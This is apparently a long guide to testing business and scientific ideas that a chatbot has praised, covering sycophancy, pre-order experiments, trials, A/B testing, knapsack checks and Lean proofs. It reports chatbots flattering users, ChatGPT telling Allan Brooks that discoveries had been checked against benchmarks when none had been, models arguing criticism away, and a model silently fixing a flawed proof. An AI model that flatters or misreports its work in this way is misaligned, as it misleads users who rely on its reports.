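Many users try to fix flattery by telling the chatbot to be brutal. Suppose the chatbot in the example then approves four of the ten successes and four of the ten failures. Its replies would feel more honest, but its approval would now have a ratio of 1, so it wouldn't help you tell good ideas from bad ones. The experiments that favor such instructions cannot rule out this result. Huang and colleagues found that asking for independent judgement tended to reduce agreement, but in two of their three sets of prompts they counted every agreement as a mistake, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

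*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained or told to resist its user may also resist good evidence. A more balanced approach is to ask the model to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. *SWAY* (2026) reports that this brought sycophancy close to zero, while simply telling the model not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired.

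A second chatbot may repeat the first one's errors, as Gemini did when Brooks first asked it. It may also be swayed by style. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites research in which model judges rated text higher when it looked familiar to them, even if a different model wrote it. Gemini may therefore favor a plan because ChatGPT has rewritten it, so it is better to describe the plan in your own plain words. Having two chatbots debate the idea may not expose its flaws either. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), debating models were more sycophantic when they were of the same kind, and more sycophantic in pairs than in groups of three.

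Users who ask repeatedly and choose the answer they like bring the bias back. Suppose a well-worded question gets approval for 60% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, so a good plan is twice as likely to be approved. If users ask up to five times and stop at the first yes, and the answers are independent, 99% of good plans will be approved, but so will 83% of bad ones. A good plan is then only about 1.2 times as likely to be approved. Rewording the question after every no has much the same effect. Users should decide on the wording and the number of sessions before they start, and count every answer.

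## How do you test a business idea on real customers?

A founder wants to build an app that plans a week's dinners from a photo of the fridge. It would cost €60 a year. A chatbot has called the idea excellent, and she expects 5% of the people who see the offer to order in advance. She can find out whether strangers will pay before she hires anyone:

1. List the assumptions that the plan needs.
2. Pick the one that is most likely to be false and would cost the most if it were.
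3. Turn it into a number.
4. Write down a pre-set threshold and a spending limit.
5. Run the cheapest test in which strangers give up money or effort.
6. Stop, change the plan or continue, following the written rule.

A chatbot can help with the first four steps, but simulated customers can't replace the strangers in the fifth.

### From assumptions to a threshold

Her plan works only if the app can recognise food in photos, people will pay €60, adverts bring in visitors for about €1 each, there are enough such people, and customers renew after a year. She can check the photo recognition in an afternoon by running some photos through an existing model, but she has to wait a year to see whether customers renew. The 5% is a guess, and if it is badly wrong she will have paid for an app that hardly anyone buys, so she tests that figure first.

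To turn this into a number, she works out the lowest rate she could live with. After payment fees, hosting and support, each order leaves her €50, so

break-even rate = cost per visitor ÷ margin per order = €1 ÷ €50 = 2%

At 5%, she would spend €20 on adverts for each order and keep €30. Neither figure includes the cost of building the app.

She decides to show the offer to 300 visitors at €1 each and to continue only if she gets ten or more orders. On average, a true order rate of 2% would bring six orders and a rate of 5% would bring 15, but the count in any one test depends partly on luck.

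| True share of visitors who order | Average orders from 300 visitors | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 6 | 8% |
| 3% | 9 | 41% |
| 4% | 12 | 76% |
| 5% | 15 | 93% |

A pass is therefore about 11 times as likely if her 5% figure is right as it is if the true figure is 2%, where she would only break even. If she had given 5% a one-in-ten chance of being right and 2% a nine-in-ten chance, a pass would raise the chance that 5% is right to about 56%.

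That ratio is an average over all passing results, so she can learn more from the exact number of orders. Getting exactly fifteen orders is about 130 times as likely if the true order rate is 5% as if it is 2%, but getting exactly ten is only 1.2 times as likely. If the idea barely passes with ten orders, she should pay for another small test rather than the whole app.

So her written rule might be: "With 15 or more orders, start building. With 10 to 14, run a trial by hand with the people who ordered. With nine or fewer, refund everyone, then either stop, or change the price or the customers once and test again. Spend no more than €600 on adverts in total." Allowing a second attempt makes it more likely that a weak plan passes by luck. A plan with a true rate of 2% both times would have a 16% chance of passing at least once, up from 8%. In *Before You Run the Experiment, Run the Hypothesis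 Checklist*, Kromer, a consultant, similarly has founders write down the customer, the problem, the solution they are testing, and what would show that it worked or that it failed.

The first test costs far less than building the app. Dennis Biesma, a Dutchman whom ChatGPT had encouraged to start an app company, hired two developers at €120 an hour each, according to Phonandroid's *ChatGPT le convainc qu'il peut devenir un entrepreneur richissime*. At those rates, €300 would pay for 75 minutes of their work. A month of 160 hours would cost €38,400, and at €30 an order the founder would need 1,280 orders to earn that back. Even if her 5% order rate is right, she would need 25,600 visitors, so a good next test is whether she can find that many at €1 each.

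Coding models may narrow this gap. Cao and Bhatia (2025) write in *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that generative AI has substantially lowered the cost of launching digital ventures. If a model can produce a rough version of the app in a weekend, testing first saves less money. But she still won't know whether anyone will pay for the app, and she may find a bad result harder to accept once it exists.

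### What a positive result proves

Tests differ in what they require of strangers, and so in how much a good result proves.

| Test | What strangers give | What a good result proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Half an hour | They have the problem and already spend time or money on it | Whether they want this solution |
| Sign-up page | An email address | The offer interests people whom the adverts reach | Whether they would pay |
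| Refundable pre-orders | €60, which they can get back | Strangers will pay this price for what the page promises | Whether the app will keep the promise, and whether they will renew |
| Hand-delivered trial | Payment and several weeks of use | People use the service and want more of it | Whether software can do the work, and whether adverts can find enough customers |

Interviews are most useful at the start, when the founder is still listing her assumptions. She should ask people what they ate last week and how they decided, because they can easily say yes to "Would you use this app?" just to be polite. If most of them say they enjoy choosing dinner in the shop, she has learned that they may not want the app before buying any adverts.

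A sign-up page and a pre-order page cost about the same to test because the main expense is adverts, so she should ask for payment when testing an assumption about payment. Email addresses would be enough to find out which of two groups is curious about the app.

In a hand-delivered trial, the founder does the app's job herself. Ten customers pay €5 for a month and send photos of their fridges, and she writes their dinner plans. She may find that the photos never show what is in the cupboard, or that people stop sending them after a week. These customers pre-ordered, so they are keener than the average visitor, and if even they stop, the business is unlikely to work.

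### Being honest with people who pre-order

People who pre-order are taking part in a test with their own money, so before they pay, the page should tell them that the app does not exist yet, when she expects to deliver it, that she may cancel, and how they can get a refund. Rules on taking payment in advance differ between countries, so she should check them first. If only six people order, she owes them the €360 she is holding and shouldn't spend it on more adverts. In the hand-delivered trial, customers should know that a person will look at the photos of their kitchens.

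Some founders put up a "buy" button for a product that doesn't exist and tell people only after they click. This misleads visitors and wastes their time. It is also a weaker test than a real sale, because nobody has paid. Promising too much causes a similar problem. If a chatbot writes a sales page that says an app will also cut the shopping bill in half, customers may be ordering an app the founder isn't going to make.

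If she is honest that the app isn't finished, she will probably lose some orders from people who would have bought a finished one. But an easy refund may add orders from people who haven't really decided. To allow for these, she can count only the orders that still stand a week after she reminds buyers that refunds are available, as long as she wrote that into the rule beforehand.

### Trials that taught founders to test

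Randomised trials offer some evidence that this discipline helps. In the first trial, Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, 2020) gave 116 Italian startups ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market. They taught one group of founders to predict how their idea would perform and test those predictions rigorously. The other founders followed their intuition about how to assess their ideas.

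The Innovation Growth Lab, which helped fund the research, reports that 40% of the first group and 35% of the second had dropped their idea within nine months. With so few startups, that gap could easily be due to chance. The groups differed much more clearly in how many switched to another idea, with 49% of the first group switching compared with 21% of the second.

The researchers then ran three more trials. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combines all four, with 759 firms in total.

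| Trial | Firms | Effect on the share dropping their idea | Effect on revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points (p = 0.647) | +€10,799 (p = 0.125) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points (p = 0.044) | +€1,517 (p = 0.136) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points (p = 0.084) | +€3,254 (p = 0.027) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points (p = 0.035) | +€12,228 (p = 0.164) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points (p = 0.001) | +€6,999 (p = 0.030) |

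The effect on dropping ideas is fairly convincing because it goes in the same direction in every trial. It is also large, given that about a third of all firms dropped their idea during the study. On average, founders who learned to test also stopped 2.7 weeks earlier. They were more likely to make exactly one major change to their product or customers (by 8.3 percentage points) and less likely to make more than two (by 3.7 percentage points).

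The revenue result is less certain because many firms earned nothing, while one earned almost €1.5 million. In a group of about 380, that firm alone would raise the average by roughly €3,900. If its founders were among those who had learned to test, it could account for more than half of the estimated gain.

Both groups learned about interviews, surveys and A/B tests, so the difference between them should come from how they used these tools. Only one group had to state why their ideas should work, turn that reasoning into hypotheses and design tests for them. In the London trial, for instance, a seller of consumer electronics thought his customers wanted a problem solved and did not care about technical details. He began advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices. He told the researchers that these sold much better than the cards he advertised in the usual way, and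 memory cards became a third of his business.

The trials are limited evidence for the founder's procedure because they tested a course, not a rule such as "ten orders from 300 visitors". The instructors also knew which group they were teaching, and the founders reported their own revenue by telephone. No one can know what the abandoned ideas would have earned. Camuffo and colleagues think the extra founders who stopped did so because they recognised poor ideas sooner. The higher revenue is consistent with that, but some good ideas were probably dropped too.

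### How few ideas work in online experiments

Large websites test enough ideas to measure how often their staff are right. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) collected the share of ideas that improved the measure a company cared about: 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, about 10% at Booking.com, Netflix and Google Ads, and 8% for Airbnb's search. They call these ballpark figures, since companies count success differently. Another third of Microsoft's ideas made the measure worse, according to Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021).

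Most of the ideas were changes to products that already worked well, which are hard to improve, so these figures aren't base rates for new businesses. But people who knew the product and its customers thought each idea was worth testing, and they were usually wrong. A few successes can still make up for the failures. AB Tasty, a company that sells testing software, reports that 20 of 250 ideas for Airbnb's search succeeded and together raised bookings by 6%.

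When good ideas are rare, many apparent successes are flukes. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if 10% of ideas work, and the experiments are large enough to detect 80% of those, about 22% of apparent successes will be flukes at the usual statistical threshold. If smaller experiments detect only 20% of the good ideas, 53% of apparent successes will be flukes.

In one published test, 12 of 75 visitors responded to a new web page, compared with 3 of 82 for the old one, a reported improvement of 337%. Kohavi and colleagues, who had worked on tens of thousands of tests, had never seen an improvement close to that size. They estimated a 63% chance that the result was false, even if a third of such ideas work. Reliably detecting a 10% improvement on that page would require 41,642 visitors for each version.

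The founder can manage with 300 visitors because 5% is two and a half times 2%, and a difference that large is easier to detect in a small sample. The same 300 would be too few to choose between two similar headlines or between prices of €55 and €60. If she split them between two versions and one got eight orders and the other five, she would learn almost nothing about which is better.

### How tests go wrong

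Orders from a few friends can ruin a test. If four friends are certain to order, the founder needs only six orders from strangers to reach ten. At a true rate of 2%, her chance of reaching ten rises from 8% to 56%. She should leave out orders from anyone she knows and anyone they sent.

Clicks are easy to mistake for sales. Suppose 60 of the 300 visitors press the pre-order button and six of them pay. The order rate is 2%, which is the number to compare with her break-even figure for orders. A chatbot asked to summarise the results might report that "20% showed strong buying intent", which counts everyone who clicked.

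Moving the threshold after the test is more tempting, because she can usually find a reason. If seven people order, she might remember that it rained, or that she needs only six to break even. If she would have accepted seven all along, a plan with a rate of 2% passes 39% of the time, and the ratio in favor of her figure falls from 11 to about 2.5. Sending the rule to a friend before the test makes it harder to forget.

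A test can also reject a good idea. Her idea would fail the test by chance about 6% of the time if the true rate were 5%, and 59% of the time if it were 3%, which is still above break-even. She accepts that risk because a plan with a 3% rate would earn little. Other failures come from faults in the test, such as a payment form that doesn't work on phones or adverts that reach people who never cook. She should place an order herself before the test starts, and list in advance the faults that would justify running it again. A fault belongs on the list only if she would also throw out a good result because of it.

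A test can also show that a product's customers aren't the people its founders expected. Mimoto, a startup that rented out electric mopeds and took part in one of the trials, expected students to ride them between classes. According to the American Association for Physician Leadership, the company put dozens of mopeds near a city campus and found that young people used them no more than older people did. Riders tended to have unpredictable journeys, and the founders decided to aim at young professionals, particularly lawyers. If they had counted only students, they would have concluded that the idea had failed and overlooked the people who were using the mopeds.

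Many businesses can't find 300 strangers. The man with the plants may have only a few dozen offices within reach. Suppose his plan works if 30% of them sign and fails if 10% do. He could visit ten offices and continue only if three or more pay for the first month. A bad plan would pass this test 7% of the time and a good one 62%. Passing would be useful evidence, because a good plan is about nine times as likely to pass as a bad one. But he would wrongly drop a good plan nearly four times in ten, a risk he could reduce by visiting more offices.

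For some products, no quick test can show whether the idea will work. Pre-orders for a new battery show that people want one with the promised properties, but not that anyone can make it. The assumption most likely to fail is about chemistry, so the first test should be in a laboratory. The first 300 users of a messaging app may leave only because their friends aren't on it. Its founder can try it in a single school, where most of a pupil's friends could join in the same week.

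## How do you test a scientific or mathematical idea?

Scientific and mathematical ideas are often cheaper to test than business ideas, because for many of them someone has already published the right answers. Allan Brooks spent about three weeks on a theory whose first practical claim he could have tested in an evening with a pencil. The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

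1. State the claim so that it could turn out to be false.
2. Look for earlier work, and for proofs that the claim is impossible.
3. Try simple and extreme cases.
4. Compare the idea with the best existing method on public data.
5. Have someone who has not seen the conversation reproduce the result.
6. Ask a specialist one precise question.

| Check | Typical cost | Errors it catches | Errors it can miss |
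|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Minutes | Theories that fit any result | Precise claims that are wrong |
| Earlier work | An evening | Rediscoveries, and claims that someone has disproved | New mistakes |
| Simple cases | An hour | Wrong formulas, broken rules, mixed-up units | Faults that appear only in hard cases |
| Public data | Days | Methods that work but are no better than existing ones | Faults in the program that does the comparing |
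| Reproduction | Days or weeks of a helper's time | Invented results, missing steps, lucky runs | Assumptions that the helper shares |
| A specialist | Minutes to write, perhaps months to wait | Objections that a newcomer would not know | Whatever the field does not know yet |

### A claim that could be false

No observation could contradict Brooks's theory that numbers change over time and gain new properties, because it doesn't specify which numbers change, when or by how much. A claim such as "On these 20 published problems, my program finds the best answer in under a minute" is better, because one failure would refute it.

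In September 2025 a writer called eggsyntax posted *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* on the forum LessWrong, as a guide for people who believe they have discovered something with a chatbot's help. Its warning signs include three that fit Brooks: a long conversation, no earlier published research in the field, and a chatbot that has assured the user he isn't crazy.

The guide's first step is to get a fresh model's opinion without saying whose idea it is, and to decide before reading the answer how much weight to give it. eggsyntax also warns against taking any criticism back to the original chatbot, which will probably argue it away. ChatGPT at first tried to do this with Gemini's objections.

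In the second step, the user writes down a hypothesis that predicts a number, designs an experiment that could refute it, and registers the prediction publicly before collecting data. Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that scientists often do good work without an experiment, for example by explaining existing measurements more simply. eggsyntax agreed with much of this, but worried that people who had been fooled would decide that they, too, could skip the experiment. Steiner's own standard is also demanding, since the newcomer must make the idea as precise as possible and show with numbers how it compares with the best current theory on existing data. That test suits a physics theory whose author has no laboratory.

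### Earlier work and impossibility results

Someone whose idea conflicts with an accepted result should find out whether that result is a proof, a well-tested law or an expert guess. If a search turns up a proof that the idea is impossible, there is no need to test it. For example, mathematicians proved in 1882 that no method can square the circle with compass and straightedge. Other obstacles are only assumptions. Computer scientists had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit on how fast any program can solve certain problems, but in October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

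Brooks's first practical claim concerned the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable load that fits). Programs have solved many large cases exactly for decades, although Milton writes that no perfect solution has been found. But nobody has a method known to be fast in every case. Such a method would settle whether P equals NP, a question that carries a million-dollar prize. A chatbot that offers one is therefore claiming to have settled that question, and almost no such claims have been correct.

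Even professionals miss earlier work. An OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions that other people had already published. A website had listed the problems as open because its owner knew of no solutions, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. In August 2026, OpenAI presented more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said at first that nobody had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

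A chatbot's assurance that an idea is new is weak evidence. It is more useful to ask the chatbot what specialists call the problem, then search for those terms and read the papers.

### The knapsack claim with four items

Suppose the bag can hold a weight of 10 and there are four items:

| Item | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 40 |
| C | 6 | 30 |
| D | 3 | 50 |

There are 16 ways to choose from four items, counting the empty bag. Any three items weigh at least 12, so at most two will fit. The best pair is B and D, which weigh 7 and are worth 90. C and D come next with 80, then B and C with 70.

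Any method that gives a total above 90 is therefore wrong. A total of 100 probably includes A, B and D, which together weigh 12. Milton reports that ChatGPT told Brooks his theory allowed new solutions because the items' weights and values could change over time. A, B and D would fit if A's weight could fall from 5 to 3, but that would be a different problem.

Extreme cases are just as quick to check. If the bag can hold nothing, the answer must be 0. If it can hold 18, everything fits and the answer must be 130.

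Getting 90 proves very little, though, because a simple rule of taking the items with the most value per unit of weight first also picks D and B. That rule fails when the choice is between one item of weight 6 worth 66 and two items of weight 5 worth 50 each. It takes the heavier item, which leaves no room for another, and gets 66 when the best total is 100. A small case can refute a method, but many bad methods will pass it, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is not far above 1.

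Physics has similar checks. A new theory of gravity has to predict that the Earth's year lasts about 365 days, and a theory of faster-than-light travel has to match the predictions of ordinary physics for a slow spacecraft. A formula that adds metres to seconds can be rejected without measuring anything.

### Published problems and encryption challenges

A method that passes the small cases can move on to the larger knapsack problems that researchers have published with their best totals. With 100 items there are about 10³⁰ possible selections, too many to list, but anyone can check a proposed answer by adding up the weights and values of the chosen items. If the total value is higher than a proven maximum, the program has a mistake. If it is lower, an existing method does better. If it is equal, the method works on that problem, and the remaining test is to compare its speed with that of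 a standard program on the same computer.

The tester should choose the problems and the threshold for success before running the test. The threshold might be matching the best total on all 20 problems and beating the standard program's time on at least 15. Otherwise someone can try 50 problems, win on three by luck and report only those three.

Claims to have broken an encryption system are even easier to test, because a successful attack reveals the secret. In one family of public challenges, the task is to factor a large number made by multiplying two undisclosed primes. Even for a small number like 3,233, finding the factors takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 53 × 61 = 3,233. In messages to experts, Brooks claimed success against "standardized post-quantum cryptographic algorithms", which are meant to resist quantum computers. These algorithms rely on other mathematical problems,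 so they need their own challenges.

A friend could also have encrypted a random sentence with standard software, kept the key and sent Brooks only the scrambled text. If Brooks had recovered it, that would have been overwhelming evidence that his method worked, since nobody could guess the sentence. The friend has to make the puzzle, because a chatbot that generates both the puzzle and the answer can always appear to have solved it. The puzzles the cryptography expert sent Brooks were a test of this kind.

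### Code and results that a chatbot reports

Brooks thought he had been testing his theory. His old laptop spent hours running code he couldn't read, and ChatGPT told him that the two of them had checked their discoveries against real benchmarks. When he asked Gemini about this on 24 May, it replied that ChatGPT had only produced text that sounded correct.

A chatbot's report of a result counts as an empirical test only if the code really ran and the user or a helper can read it well enough to see what it measured. A program can print "record broken" whatever happens, ignore the weight limit, or compare the new method with a deliberately weak version of the old one.

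Someone who can't read code can still test a program by changing an input. If item A's value rises from 10 to 100, the best choice becomes A and D, worth 150, and a program that still prints 90 isn't solving the problem. This test exposes a fixed answer but not an unfair comparison, so it is also worth paying a programmer for an hour to read the code.

### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

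The nearest thing to an experiment for a mathematical proof is checking it with a program such as Lean. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already checked. The proof must also avoid the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap, and must not add new axioms. A proof that meets these conditions leaves very little doubt that the formal theorem is true.

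The formal theorem may not be the one the user had in mind. Suppose Brooks had asked for a Lean proof that his method solves the knapsack problem, and the chatbot had written this theorem: "Every knapsack problem has a selection that no other selection beats." That theorem is true, because a finite list of totals always has a highest one, and Lean would accept a proof of it. But it doesn't mention his method. Someone who understands Lean has to compare the theorem and its definitions with the original claim, which usually takes much less time than checking the proof by hand.

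The proof in Lean can also differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model corrected the factors and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could have concluded that his own argument was right. Trying x = 0 would have exposed the error, since the original expression gives 1 and the faulty version gives −1.

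Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in a much larger case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and published a written proof with a Lean version. One estimate in the written proof needs control of four extra derivatives (rates of change), but the Lean version needs five, so the Lean result is weaker at that point. Elsewhere the two versions use different arguments. The researchers say the Lean check can't be used to confirm the written proof, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong. Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs.

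Using Lean also takes a lot of work. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs mathematical tests for models, calls formalising a breakthrough "essentially an entirely separate project". Trying it early can still help an amateur, because a theorem about numbers that "gain new properties" can't be written in Lean until someone defines those properties.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Strong results from the best models need the same checks. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten when the mathematicians tested them, and experts accepted two. The models' confidence was no guide to which two would be accepted. OpenAI entered an unreleased model and acknowledged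 in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. It came to believe that at least six of its ten attempts were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those six.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors.

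The warning proved right within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI*, on the blog thezvi, points out that all three came from a group of manuscripts without Lean proofs. OpenAI also corrected proofs, hypotheses and citations in 14 others (listed in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*). The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, but this is not an error rate, because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest.

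About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, but a Lean version can't establish whether a result is new or important, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

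News coverage is a poor guide to what experts have confirmed. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them.

This record is far better than anything a chatbot produced for Brooks, and it is evidence against assuming that an idea is wrong because a model helped with it. But OpenAI has expert staff, Lean versions of many proofs and hundreds of mathematicians looking for mistakes, while someone using a chatbot at home has to arrange such checks themselves.

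### Someone who has not seen the conversation

Someone who is asked to reproduce the result should get the claim, the data and the instructions, but not the chat. Brooks's friends became enthusiastic themselves after seeing screenshots of ChatGPT's enthusiasm. A helper who has to rely on the instructions will notice if a step is missing or if the program works on only one computer. If the result depends on chance, the helper should repeat the test several times and report every run.

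Sutherland holds OpenAI to a similar standard. According to Engadget, he told Scientific American that people should treat claims that a single agent solved these problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and replicate them. He doubts the claims about how the model found the proofs. Mathematicians can check the proofs without the model, just as a helper can check a knapsack answer without knowing where it came from.

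### One question for a specialist

By this stage the user has something a specialist can judge quickly. The user might write, "The attached program matched the best known total on 20 published knapsack problems and took half as long as the standard solver. Is there a faster method I should compare it with?" A specialist might answer in one line, naming a better method or a flaw in the choice of problems. Brooks instead announced that he had a new mathematical framework and had broken an encryption system, and nobody could check these claims without first working out what he meant.

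eggsyntax advises writing the shortest possible version, linking to the data and saying in one sentence why the result matters. Scientists are receiving more claimed breakthroughs than ever, the guide warns, and will take a claim less seriously if its author dwells on its importance.

Style can also make experts suspicious of AI-written work from a well-known company. The computer scientist Yuen complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that one of OpenAI's proofs explains routine steps at length and then introduces the crucial one without comment. When he reads a paper like that, he normally wonders what the writer is hiding. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the 722 manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. If Sutherland is right that most of the results will hold up, experts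 who delete such emails will sometimes delete correct work.

Outsiders do make discoveries. In 2022, David Smith, a retired print technician in England who liked to play with shapes, found a shape that seemed to cover a flat surface without ever repeating its pattern. Mathematicians had been looking for a single shape that could do this for decades. Smith cut copies out of card and fitted them together, then wrote to Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist who could try the shape for himself. They published a proof with two others the following year.

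If nobody answers, a newcomer can write to whoever wrote the closest earlier paper, or ask a graduate student, who may have more time than a famous professor. He can also post the claim publicly with his program and data, so that anyone can test it. Meanwhile he should keep his job and limit what he spends on the idea, because an unanswered email is no new reason to believe it.
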